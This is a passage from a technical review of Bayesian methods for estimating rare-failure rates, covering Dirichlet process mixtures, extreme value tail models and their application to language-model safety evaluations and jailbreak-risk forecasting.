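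The simulations used the plain Dirichlet process and Antoniak's mixture of Dirichlet processes, which puts priors on α and on the parameters of the base distribution. Despite its name, Antoniak's model has no kernel. For each setting, the simulations drew 10,000 samples and recorded how often the limit was too low, against a target of 5%.

| Model | True distribution | n = 10 | n = 30 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
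|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process, α = 10, normal base | Normal | 0% | 21.4% | 7.5% | 11.8% | 5.8% |
| Dirichlet process, α = 100, normal base | Normal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| Mixture of Dirichlet processes | Normal | 9.7% | 12.2% | 7.5% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Dirichlet process, α = 10, normal base | Laplace | 59.2% | 20.9% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 6.1% |
| Mixture of Dirichlet processes | Laplace | 14.7% | 13.8% | 8.5% | 7.8% | 5.8% |
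| Single normal distribution | Laplace | 11.3% | 11.1% | 11.0% | 10.8% | 7.7% |

The Laplace distribution has heavier tails than the normal. With ten observations and α = 10, a normal base made the limit too low in 59% of the Laplace samples and in none of the normal ones. The prior supplied half the information, and it was correct only for the normal samples.

The error rate also jumps as the sample grows. With α = 1 and normal data, the limit was too low in 4.1% of samples of size 60 and 18.0% of samples of size 61. This happens because the limit is usually one of the observed values. When α is close to zero and n = 61, the posterior for the share of the population below the second-highest value is Beta(60, 1). The posterior probability that this share exceeds 95% is 1 − 0.95^60, or 95.4%, so the method uses the second-highest value as the limit. In repeated samples, however, the share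 follows Beta(60, 2) and exceeds 95% only 82% of the time. The posterior overstates this probability because it leaves almost no probability above the highest observed value.

The same calculation applies to rarer failures. For a tail rate of one in 1,000, Choi and colleagues' sample-size rule requires 2,996 runs. With that many runs and α near zero, the limit moves from the highest score to the second-highest and would be too low in about 20% of repeated tests.

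They also tried making α grow with the sample size, n. With α = 0.3n, the prior keeps 23% of the weight however large n is. Even with 1,000 observations, intervals from a normal base contained an average of 93.6% of a Laplace population, instead of the intended 95%. They recommend that α grow more slowly than n, for example in proportion to √n.

In their real example, 25 measurements of a drug's potency, the choice of α determined whether the drug met its specification of 90% to 110% of the reference potency. Using a normal base centred at 100 with a standard deviation of 5, the tolerance interval was 92.1 to 107.9 for α = 1, which passes, and 88.1 to 111.9 for α = 10, which fails.

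### A separate model for the tail

Instead of asking one mixture to describe every score, an analyst can fit a flexible mixture to the bulk and a generalized Pareto distribution to the scores above a cut-off u. Extreme value theory supports this choice because, for a wide range of distributions, scores above a high enough cut-off approximately satisfy

P(score > u + x, given score > u) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

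Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives a power law with tail index 1/ξ, zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ gives a highest possible score. If a share φ of scores exceeds u, the tail rate at a failure threshold t is

φ × (1 + ξ(t − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

According to *How much can a human being lift?* (2026), which models Olympic weightlifting, Behrens and colleagues introduced the Bayesian form in 2004 with a simple distribution for the bulk. Do Nascimento, Gamerman and Lopes replaced that distribution with a mixture of gamma distributions in 2012. Both groups estimated the cut-off together with the other parameters, as does the weightlifting model, which uses a mixture of normals. The density may jump at the cut-off. Do Nascimento and his co-authors argued, however, that averaging over uncertain cut-offs removes the jump's effect on predictions about the tail.

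*A Semiparametric Bayesian Extreme Value Model Using a Dirichlet Process Mixture* (Fuquene, 2013) uses a Dirichlet process mixture of gammas for the bulk of the distribution. Fuquene tested the model on 200 draws from a mixture of two gammas joined to a generalized Pareto tail (ξ = 0.4, σ = 3) at 11, the 90% quantile. The model recovered the cut-off and the 95% quantile well. An earlier version, *A Semiparametric Bayesian Approach for Extreme Values Using Dirichlet Process Mixture* (2012), reported accurate 95% and 99% quantiles from 100 draws.

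A sample of 200 has only about 20 draws above the cut-off, so the standard error of ξ is about 0.3. An error of that size has little effect at the 95% quantile, which is 13.4, but a large effect at a score of 100. With σ fixed at 3, the tail rate at 100 is 1 in 10 million for ξ = 0.1, 1.7 in 10,000 for the true value of 0.4, and 12 in 10,000 for ξ = 0.7.

### What the cut-off does to extreme quantiles

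A low cut-off includes ordinary scores that don't follow the tail model, while a high one leaves few scores to fit. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 ways of choosing the cut-off and applies most of them to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova, Italy. It compares their estimates of the 100-year level, which a summer's largest daily total has a 1% chance of exceeding.

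The generalized Pareto fits gave levels from 108 to 125 mm. Methods that mostly use Hill's estimator, which assumes a power-law tail, gave levels from 48 to 348 mm. The lowest figure is wrong, because 41 of the observed totals exceeded 48.5 mm.

The table shows three of the generalized Pareto fits. The last two columns extend them to more extreme rainfall.

| Cut-off | Totals above it | ξ | 100-year level | Chance that a total exceeds 200 mm | Chance that a total exceeds 300 mm |
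|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6 mm | 663 | 0.08 | 109.5 mm | 8 × 10^−6 | 3 × 10^−7 |
| 22.5 mm | 332 | 0.12 | 114.8 mm | 2 × 10^−5 | 1.5 × 10^−6 |
| 37.9 mm | 100 | 0.24 | 124.6 mm | 7 × 10^−5 | 1.3 × 10^−5 |

Between the lowest and highest of these cut-offs, the 100-year level rises by 14%, but the estimated chance of exceeding 300 mm rises about 40-fold.

Estimating the cut-off inside the model accounts for uncertainty about it, but also lets the fit to the bulk affect the tail estimate. In Belzile and Davison's fits to the same data, ξ was 0.08 with a Weibull distribution for the bulk and 0.16 with a gamma. A Dirichlet process mixture is more flexible, but they warn that it takes more computation and that the sampler may fail to converge. *Flexible extreme thresholds through generalised Bayesian model averaging* (2025) averages over several cut-offs, which makes the estimate depend less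 on any one of them, but the analyst still has to decide which to include and how to weight them.

Belzile and Davison also ran simulations in which they estimated the 99.9% quantile from 2,000 draws, only two of which exceed it on average. No method was best for every distribution. The best cut-off was usually between the 87% and 90% quantiles, close to the 90% that *Modeling Extreme Events in the Presence of Inlier* (2025) describes as a common choice.

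Their calculations with a million scores above the cut-off give another case where the correct limiting shape is a poor choice at a finite threshold. A lognormal distribution has a limiting ξ of zero. Above its 80% quantile, the best fit has ξ = 0.28 and puts the 99.9% quantile only 2.8% too high, while fixing ξ at zero puts it about 50% too low. But further into the tail, where the true rate is 1 in a million, the better fit would give a rate of about 4 in a million.

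### The case for a single mixture

Nieto-Barajas objects that models fitted only above a cut-off ignore information in the bulk of the data. In his mixture, the components' locations act as cut-offs, and the model estimates them together with its other parameters. His kernel becomes a generalized Pareto distribution when its shape parameter is 1, so the mixture can reproduce a generalized Pareto tail without a sharp boundary between bulk and tail.

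This removes one arbitrary choice, but when few scores are extreme, the estimated tail still depends largely on the prior for the tail index. Supporters of a separate tail model doubt that the non-extreme scores can help much in estimating the tail. CRAN's *Package {CausalMixGPD}* argues that fully nonparametric methods lack a rigorous way to extrapolate. It documents software that adds an optional generalized Pareto tail to a Dirichlet process mixture.

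The simulations don't settle this disagreement, because none of them compares the two approaches on the same data. Nieto-Barajas compared his model with other priors and a single kernel, and Palacios Ramírez and colleagues compared mixtures with each other. Belzile and Davison left joint models of bulk and tail out of their simulations because such models usually don't address the choice of cut-off.

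### Truths that suit the method

Most of these tests used a true distribution that favoured the model. Nieto-Barajas drew his data from two copies of his own kernel. Fuquene drew from the same type of model he fitted and centred the prior for the cut-off on the sample's 90% quantile, where the true cut-off lay. Such tests can show that the software works and that the data are informative when the assumptions hold, but not how large the error is when the assumptions fail.

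Belzile and Davison criticise simulations that join two distributions at a cut-off, because the sharp break makes the cut-off easier to find and real data seldom have such a break. They used 16 other distributions, including gamma, lognormal and Cauchy. A wider range of distributions makes it harder for a method to succeed by luck, although the range still reflects a judgement about which tails are plausible. They chose theirs partly with rainfall, wind and temperature in mind, and risk scores from AI systems may behave differently.

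A harder test would make the dangerous, heavy component in Nieto-Barajas's simulation rare, with 0.1% of the probability instead of 30%. A sample of 500 would then contain no draws from it 61% of the time. The true tail rate at a score of 1,000 would be about 5 in 100,000. If α stayed at 0.32, the fitted mixture would give about 17 in 100,000, almost all from the prior on components absent from the sample.

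## Mixture models fitted to language model evaluations

Researchers have fitted mixtures to language model evaluations, modeling either the harm scores of individual outputs or how the failure probability varies across prompts. Nobody knows the true tail of either distribution for a real language model, so it matters how much of each estimate comes from the data and how much from the mixture's assumptions.

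### A mixture for harm scores

*Embracing Ambiguity* (Long, 2026) proposes a dependent Dirichlet process mixture for harm scores between 0 and 1. This is a family of related mixtures, one for each combination of prompt, decoding settings and stakeholder. Decoding settings control how a language model picks its next word. For example, temperature sets how random the choice is, and top-p restricts it to the most probable words. A stakeholder is a person or group with typical prompts, typical settings and a view of how much harm is acceptable.

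Every combination uses the same components, each with a Beta kernel, but gives them different weights. The weights come from stick-breaking, and the fraction taken at the k-th break is

v_k = 1/(1 + exp(−g_k)),

where g_k is a weighted sum of features of the prompt, the settings and the stakeholder.

Suppose the first component describes seriously harmful outputs and has the kernel Beta(8, 2), which puts 22.5% of its probability above 0.9. If a higher temperature raises g₁ from −4 to −2, the component's weight rises from 1.8% to 11.9%. Its contribution to the rate of scores above 0.9 then rises from 0.4% to 2.7%.

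Sharing components across settings helps with rare failures because an evaluator can learn the shape of a harmful component at settings where it is common and apply it where it is rare. This works only if the shape stays the same across settings. If a higher temperature also made the worst outputs more extreme, the model would need an extra component to represent them.

Long calculates the tail rate, quantiles and conditional value at risk (CVaR) from the fitted mixture. CVaR is the average score among the worst outputs, such as the worst 5%. The printed formula divides by 0.05 twice, which would make CVaR 20 times too large, but the accompanying text describes the usual definition. CVaR at the 5% level is a poor guide to very rare failures, because an output that scores 1 and occurs once in 10,000 runs can raise it by at most 0.002.

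The paper has two experiments. The first is a simulation with two settings, temperature and top-p, and three harm modes whose weights vary with the settings in a wave pattern. Long compared the mixture with three alternatives:

- a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth surface to the scores;
- a quantile regression forest, which estimates quantiles with many decision trees;
- a Beta-binomial model.

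The Gaussian process followed the smooth trends but missed the separate modes and often underestimated the tail risk from the worst mode. The mixture recovered the set of settings with near-minimal risk and gave calibrated intervals. Long also used a neural network to choose which combinations of prompt and settings to test next, which took 40% fewer evaluations than spreading them evenly.

The second experiment used an open language model and two public sets of prompts, with ten outputs per prompt. An automatic toxicity detector, calibrated on a small set of human ratings, scored the outputs. Long also simulated three stakeholder groups. Average toxicity was low at many settings, but CVaR rose sharply when temperature was high and top-p was low. Choosing the tests sequentially reduced model calls by 30% for the same posterior width.

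Neither experiment compares kernels. The three alternatives differ from the mixture in their whole approach, so the results don't show how much the estimated tail depends on the Beta kernel. The dependence could be strong. A Beta(1, 9) component has a mean of 0.1 and puts one in a billion of its probability above 0.9. A normal component on the logit scale with the same median and 90th percentile puts 1.4 in a million there, about 1,400 times as much. The two would be hard to tell apart with ten outputs per prompt.

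Long also does not check the tail on held-out data, for example by generating many more outputs at a few settings and counting how many exceed a high threshold. The simulation has a known tail, but Long describes the mixture's advantage there only in words, without error figures for the tail rate. The simulated truth was also a mixture with changing weights, which suits the method. In the second experiment, the shorter test gave an equally certain estimate, as measured by posterior width, but that estimate could still be wrong. Long fits the mixture with variational inference, which tends to understate uncertainty.

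The rule for choosing tests could miss rare failures because it favours combinations whose predicted average harm is uncertain or close to the threshold. A combination that nearly always produces harmless outputs but very occasionally produces a catastrophic one has low average harm, so it may get few tests.

Calibration also affects the tail. One method Long suggests, isotonic regression, fits a rising step function from the detector's scores to human ratings. Every output that scores above the highest in the calibration set then gets the same calibrated score. With a small calibration set, a few human ratings could therefore determine how many outputs count as extreme.

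### Independent estimates for each prompt

The second use of mixtures starts from pass/fail results for several runs of each prompt. The average per-prompt failure probability is the failure rate for a single run on a random prompt. The spread around that average shows whether a few prompts cause most of the failures and determines what happens when people try the same prompt repeatedly.

The simplest approach treats the prompts separately. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of a 2025 workshop paper by Longjohn and co-authors, gives each prompt its own Beta prior and updates it with that prompt's results alone. Sampling each prompt's probability from its posterior then gives a posterior for any summary of the benchmark, such as the average, the worst prompt or the number of prompts above a threshold.

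These summaries can differ greatly from the result of one run. An AI agent answered 17 of 27 web-search questions correctly in a single run, but the most probable number it would answer correctly more than 90% of the time was 6. For a set of 100 harmful requests, Kher and colleagues found a 90% posterior probability that the model refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time.

They also choose each new run to reduce uncertainty about the number of prompts above the threshold. This saved over 40% of the runs on the two agent benchmarks, but it brought no clear saving on the harmful requests when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate. Under a uniform prior, a prompt needs 58 refusals in a row before the posterior probability of exceeding that threshold reaches 95%, so nearly every prompt needs many runs. For an 80% threshold, 13 refusals are enough, and the method saved 54–84% of the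 runs at thresholds of 80% or lower.

Independent priors give misleading estimates when failures are rare. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 prompts ten times each and sees no failures. With an independent uniform prior on each prompt's failure rate, each posterior is Beta(1, 11), which has a mean of 1/12, or 8.3%. The average failure rate over the 100 prompts has the same posterior mean, with a 95% interval of roughly 6.8% to 9.8%. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the evaluator would be nearly certain that the system fails in more than 6% of runs.

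Each prior is vague on its own, but 100 independent ones together imply a confident belief, before the test, that the average failure rate is close to 50%. Ten runs per prompt are too few to overcome that belief. Priors concentrated near zero would avoid the problem, but the estimate would then depend on how concentrated they were.

The effect also appears in real data. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, tested whether small language models invent JavaScript packages that do not exist. One model did so in 4% of runs, but the estimate with an independent uniform prior for each prompt was 7%, with an interval from 6% to 9%. This prior is equivalent to adding one imagined failure and one imagined pass to each prompt's 25 runs, which is enough to produce the change.

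Kher and colleagues list treating prompts as independent as a limitation and suggest a hierarchical model, in which results from some prompts inform the estimates for others. Their posteriors also describe only the prompts in the benchmark, so for a new prompt their current model returns the prior, however many runs the evaluator has made.

### One shared Beta distribution

A hierarchical model treats the per-prompt failure probabilities as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the prompts together. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single Beta(a, b) as the common distribution to predict the share of harmful requests that a model will answer at least once in N tries, using far fewer than N tries per request.

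A request with failure probability p survives N tries with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that survive:

Γ(a + b)Γ(b + N) / (Γ(b)Γ(a + b + N)) ≈ (Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)) × N^(−a).

For large N, the share of requests without a failure therefore falls as a power of N, and the exponent a depends on how many requests have failure probabilities near zero. This exponent acts as a tail index for 1/p, the average number of tries until the first failure.

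The most accurate version of the method, called SABER, takes only the exponent a from the fitted distribution. If a share s of requests has survived n tries, the predicted share surviving N tries is s × (n/N)^a. Feng and colleagues compared this with a baseline that takes each request's observed failure rate as its true failure probability. The baseline therefore assumes that a request with no failures in n tries will never fail.

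The SABER evaluation covered 159 requests and twelve combinations of prompting method, language model and automatic judge. With 100 tries per request, SABER's predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve errors average 1.66.) In one case, 75.2% of requests actually failed at least once, while SABER predicted 74.3% and the baseline predicted 63.4%.

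That is a large improvement, although nine of SABER's twelve predictions were too low and only two were too high. The worst prediction was 82.5%, when the true share was 88.6%. The method was fairly robust to a smaller benchmark. With 40 requests instead of 159, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

Failures were frequent in all twelve cases, with at least 72% of the requests failing within 1,000 tries. A longer extrapolation would depend much more on the assumption of a Beta distribution. For example, with a = 0.4 and b = 4, the values that Feng and colleagues used in a simulation, about 4.8% of requests have a failure probability below one in 10,000. An alternative distribution could be identical except that these requests never fail. In a test with 159 requests and 100 tries each, the two distributions would give the same results about 98% of the time, and their predictions for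 1,000 tries differ by only about 0.1 percentage points. After a million tries, however, 0.7% of requests would not yet have failed under the Beta distribution, compared with 4.8% under the alternative.

A single Beta distribution can also have the wrong shape. It can have peaks at 0 and 1, but it can't have two peaks in between. *HiBayES*, a statistical toolkit from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes an analysis of success rates on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. The rates had two peaks, and a Beta-binomial model fitted them better than a binomial model, which lacks the extra variation. This supports letting success rates vary between tasks, but it doesn't show that a Beta distribution describes that variation accurately near zero.

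### Clusters of similar prompts

Llewellyn and colleagues instead assume that prompts with similar wording have the same failure probability. They convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group prompts with close embeddings into clusters. Because the number of clusters is unknown, they consider each possible number. For each one, a standard clustering algorithm assigns the prompts to clusters, and every cluster gets one failure probability with a uniform prior. They then give more weight to the numbers of clusters that explain the results well.

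They applied this to four sets of test prompts and two small language models, with 25 runs per prompt. In cross-validation, clustering reduced prediction error by 4–73%. The usual practice of counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Two kinds of embedding gave similar results, which suggests the gain did not depend on one measure of similarity.

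The prior on the number of clusters has a mean of about half the number of prompts. For 100 prompts, it puts about 95% of its probability between 37 and 65 clusters, which is narrower than Llewellyn and colleagues suggest when they call it relatively diffuse. Their sampler draws the number of clusters from this prior and then reweights the draws, so 10,000 draws would almost certainly include none with only ten clusters. They report that the results were robust to other diffuse priors and changed only under particularly informative ones.

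The method also changes the quantity it estimates. The overall score averages over clusters, so a cluster of 20 near-identical prompts counts as much as a single unusual prompt. This makes sense if the benchmark's writers repeated some prompts arbitrarily. But if users send some kinds of request 20 times as often as others, the evaluator should weight the clusters by those frequencies.

For rare failures, the main concern is the assumption that all prompts in a cluster have the same failure probability. Suppose one prompt in a cluster of ten fails 10% of the time and the other nine never fail. The model would estimate a failure probability of about 1% for all ten. The average is correct, but the model would predict that nearly all ten prompts fail at least once if each is tried 1,000 times, when only one does. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest extending the model to let probabilities vary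 within clusters.

### A Dirichlet process over the probabilities

A Dirichlet process can group prompts by their results instead of their wording. Liu (1996), in *Nonparametric Hierarchical Bayes via Sequential Imputations*, developed such a model, a Dirichlet process mixture with a binomial kernel, for items whose probabilities of success may differ. The unknown distribution of these probabilities has a Dirichlet process prior with a Beta base distribution. Two items can therefore have the same probability, and fitting the model to the counts shows which items probably do.

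The simpler models are limiting cases of this one, determined by the concentration parameter α. As α approaches zero, all items share one probability, and the analyst can pool their results. As α grows without limit, each item gets its own probability, and the posteriors are the same as with independent Beta priors. For 100 prompts with ten runs each and no failures, and a uniform base distribution, the estimated average failure rate is 0.1% when α approaches zero and 8.3% when it grows without limit, so the choice of α can change the estimate by a factor of more than 80.

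Liu's example uses data from Beckett and Diaconis, who flicked thumbtacks and recorded how often they landed point up. The data contain 320 sets of nine flicks, from 16 tacks, two people and ten surfaces, and Liu treated each set as coming from a different tack. He used a uniform base distribution and, for each of four values of α, estimated the distribution of the probability that a new tack lands point up.

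| α | Clusters expected before seeing the data | Weight of the uniform base for a new tack | Effective number of independent draws, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.03% | 26 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 0.3% | 227 |
| 5 | 21 | 1.5% | 286 |
| 10 | 35 | 3.0% | 300 |

For small α, the estimated distribution had two peaks, which became less distinct as α increased. The peaks stayed near 0.52 and 0.79 when Liu fixed the number of clusters. Liu suggested that the two people might have flicked the tacks differently, and noted that an ordinary model with a single Beta distribution could not have revealed the peaks. The curve for α = 0.1 is less reliable than the others because it depends on the equivalent of only 26 independent draws.

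Donald and Swanson (2025), in *The iterated Dirichlet process and applications to Bayesian inference*, repeated the analysis for α = 1 and α = 10 and got similar curves. They also proved that Liu's computing method is valid when the variables have no joint density, as in this model. The original proof required one.

The data leave α very uncertain. The maximum likelihood estimate is 1.02, but Liu's variance for its logarithm, 0.826, implies an approximate 95% range from 0.17 to 6. That range includes curves with clear peaks and much smoother ones. Liu therefore suggested giving α a prior and averaging over it. Nonparametric maximum likelihood, which uses no prior, put all the probability on three values, 0.44, 0.60 and 0.81. A curve with two peaks is thus about as plausible a description of the same 2,880 flicks as three separate spikes.

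### What m runs per prompt can identify

More thumbtacks would not fully resolve this ambiguity, because nine flicks per tack provide only limited information. The same limit applies to all four models of the spread between prompts.

Suppose that each prompt's failure probability p comes from an unknown distribution and that the evaluator runs each prompt m times. The probability of seeing exactly k failures on a random prompt is

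C(m, k) × E[p^k (1 − p)^(m−k)],

where E is the average over prompts. Multiplying out the bracket gives only powers of p from k to m. The probabilities of all possible counts therefore depend only on the first m moments of the distribution, E[p], E[p²], …, E[p^m].

The reverse is also true. If y is the number of failures in m runs, then for every j up to m

E[p^j] = E[C(y, j)] / C(m, j).

With two runs per prompt, for instance, E[p²] is the share of prompts that fail both times. An evaluator who ran unlimited prompts m times each could learn the first m moments of p exactly, but nothing else about its distribution.

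Many questions depend on higher moments. For example, the share of prompts that fail at least once in N tries is 1 − E[(1 − p)^N], which depends on the first N moments. The table gives two pairs of distributions, all with an average failure rate of 0.1%.

| Runs per prompt | Failure probabilities | Prompts that fail at least once in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every prompt fails 0.1% of the time | 63% |
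| 1 | 0.1% of prompts always fail, the rest never do | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% of prompts fail 1% of the time, the rest never do | 10% |
| 2 | 2.7% of prompts fail 1.9% of the time, the rest 0.05% of the time | 41% |

The first two distributions are the extreme cases, because any other distribution with the same average gives a share between 0.1% and 63%. With one run per prompt, both produce a failure on one prompt in 1,000, so no sample of prompts, however large, can distinguish them. A second run per prompt would distinguish them, because repeated failures on the same prompt are a thousand times as common under the second distribution. But two runs cannot distinguish the other pair, since under either distribution one prompt in 100,000 fails both times.

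A Bayesian model cannot get around this. Two distributions with the same first m moments give every possible data set the same probability, so their relative odds after the test are the same as in the prior. Each of the four models therefore fills the gap with an assumption:

- Independent Beta priors assume that one prompt's results say nothing about another's.
- A shared Beta distribution has two parameters, and one run per prompt determines only the average a/(a + b). Two or more runs can determine both, but only because the model excludes every other shape.
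- Clustering treats ten prompts with m runs each as one prompt with 10m runs. If there is only one run per prompt, the data cannot show whether the prompts in a cluster have equal probabilities or merely the right average.
- A Dirichlet process allows any shape, and its base distribution and α decide between shapes with the same first m moments.

The thumbtack data have nine flicks per tack, which give nine moments. A distribution with five spikes has nine free numbers (five positions and four weights), so an unlimited number of tacks could identify it if the analyst knew that there were no more than five spikes. With α = 1, Liu's posterior mean for the number of clusters among the 320 tacks was 6.3.

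The limit is less severe when m is large and N is not much larger. A standard result on Chebyshev polynomials shows that a polynomial of degree m can match (1 − p)^N to within 2 × exp(−m²/N) for every p. For m = 100 and N = 1,000, this error is below 0.0001. Two distributions with the same first 100 moments therefore differ by less than 0.02 percentage points in the share of prompts that fail at least once in 1,000 tries.

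This helps explain why SABER extrapolated so well from 100 tries to 1,000. With enough requests, the data would have nearly determined the answer whatever the shape of the distribution, and the Beta assumption mainly reduced the noise from having only 159 requests. For N = 10,000, the same formula gives an error of 0.74, which is too large to be useful. As a rough guide, predictions for N tries from m runs per prompt need an assumption about the shape unless N is well below m².

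In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) present data showing the difference between the average and the spread. They ran 5,694 prompts five times each on two language models, then 150 times each in a separate test.

| | First model, 5 runs | First model, 150 runs | Second model, 5 runs | Second model, 150 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
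| Share of unsafe answers | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe answer | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the average, but they missed about half of the first model's failing prompts and more than two thirds of the second's. If every prompt had the first model's average failure probability of 7.5%, about 1,840 prompts would have failed at least once within five runs, and nearly all prompts would have failed within 150. The failures were therefore concentrated on a minority of prompts.

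A Beta distribution that matches the two five-run figures for the first model predicts about 1,460 failing prompts in 150 runs, close to the actual 1,554. The same method predicts about 210 for the second model, but the actual number was 290. Sampling error may explain part of this gap, because the second prediction is based on only 84 failing prompts. Errors by the automatic judge also matter, because even occasional false alarms over 150 runs would add safe prompts to the count. The judge agreed with a human rater on 80% of 200 answers.

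Information about the prompts can add to what the counts provide. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the wording of the prompts and the results of the first five runs, then used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. For the first language model, the top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of the prompts that failed later, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Similar prompts therefore tend to have similar failure probabilities, as clustering assumes. The similarity is far from complete, since 59% of the prompts in that top tenth produced no failure in 150 runs.

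An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between more prompts and more runs per prompt. With T runs in total and m runs per prompt, the variance of the estimated average failure rate is

(E[p(1 − p)] + m × Var(p)) / T,

so one run per prompt gives the most precise average. If p follows Beta(0.1, 9.9) and T is 1,000, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points with 1,000 prompts run once and 0.42 with 100 prompts run ten times. The second design is about a third less precise, but only the second provides any information about how the failures are spread.

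## Tail forecasts checked against larger samples

The most direct way to test a tail estimate is to make it from a small sample and check it against a much larger one. Researchers have done this for language models, with small samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and simulated deployments of up to 500,000. Most of their methods are not Bayesian, and none fits a Dirichlet process mixture. But such a mixture also relies on an assumed shape for the tail beyond the highest observed score, and these experiments show how well such assumptions hold.

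### A straight line through the highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the per-prompt failure probability p, which they call the elicitation probability, and convert it into a risk score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

A prompt that fails once in a million runs scores −2.63, one that fails once in 10,000 runs scores −2.22, and one that fails half the time scores 0.37. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores follow a straight line,

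log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, and a is negative. Extreme value theory supports this for many distributions. The line is equivalent to a generalized Pareto tail with ξ = 0, so the method fixes a number that the tail models in the simulations had to estimate.

A forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure p for each of the m test prompts and convert it to a score.
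2. Estimate the share of prompts above the i-th highest score as about i/m.
3. Fit a line to the ten highest scores by least squares.
4. Solve the line for the score that one prompt in n exceeds, which is −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability. (The formula in the paper has the wrong sign on b.)

Suppose that, on the line from a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above one in 10,000. Then a is −5.68 and b is −19.5. On this line, each tenfold increase in prompt rarity multiplies −log p by 2/3.

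| One prompt in | −log p | Failure probability it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

If the line holds throughout, the failure rate for one run on a random prompt is about 1.3 in a million. An evaluator who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would have a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures, but a million runs in deployment would have a 73% chance of producing at least one. About 90% of the failure rate comes from prompts rarer than one in 1,000, where the line is extrapolated.

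The line also gives S the same tail as a Beta kernel with second parameter −a, here 5.68. When p is close to 1, −log p is close to 1 − p, so the line makes S proportional to (1 − p)^(−a), as that kernel does.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They divided the prompts into small tests and large simulated deployments. To save time, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a model can calculate without generating answers. Their baseline fits a single normal curve to all the scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

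| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest per-prompt failure probability in deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a high failure probability, from 100 test prompts | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| The same share, from 1,000 test prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure in deployment, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The normal curve's error in the second quantity grew as the test became larger. The curve's fit depends mostly on ordinary scores, so adding more of them can make the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate of the tail. A mixture of normals would fit the high scores better, but its tail would still be thin.

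The straight line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, and the normal curve 72% of the time. The line's average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, yet Jones and colleagues report that 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the method usually works well but sometimes fails badly, and it gives no interval to show the evaluator how far off a forecast might be. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work, and a Bayesian version could supply them.

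A smaller experiment sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword, such as a key ingredient. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The probabilities were probably much higher here, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

### Rank error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where these forecasts go wrong. They compare the forecast with the highest score in deployment and split the difference into parts:

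forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − missing-component term + remainder.

They measure each term in units of the tail's local slope, which is how much the score rises when prompts become e (about 2.72) times rarer.

The rank term appears even when the tail is exactly straight. The method places the highest of m test scores at a survival of 1/(m + 1), but the true survival at that score varies from test to test, and its logarithm is on average lower than that of 1/(m + 1). The fitted line therefore tends to rise too quickly, and solving it for the score raises the forecast further. With ten scores, the average error is +0.8 units for a deployment ten times the size of the test, +1.5 units for one 100 times as large and +2.3 units for one 1,000 times as large.

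One unit is 0.18 in the worked forecast. If the true tail followed that line exactly, the average highest score among 100,000 prompts would correspond to a failure probability of about 2.5%, and the average forecast from 1,000 prompts to about 5.9%.

Better positions for the scores can remove this bias but not the random variation. For a test of 44 prompts and a deployment of 891, the root mean squared error is 3.2 units. Any forecast that uses only the ten highest scores, and shifts and scales with them, has a root mean squared error of at least 2.3 units. In the worked example, an error of three units would change a forecast of 1.7% to about 9% or 0.1%.

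In a Dirichlet process mixture, uncertainty about the weights and parameters of the upper components corresponds to the rank term. A credible bound from full posterior draws includes this uncertainty because the posterior does not give each score a fixed position. A mixture also uses the lower scores, which can reduce the error only if the kernel correctly relates them to the tail.

### Curvature error

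The curvature term is zero if the true tail is exponential and so follows the line, positive if the tail is lighter than exponential, and negative if it is heavier. A positive term means the forecast is too high.

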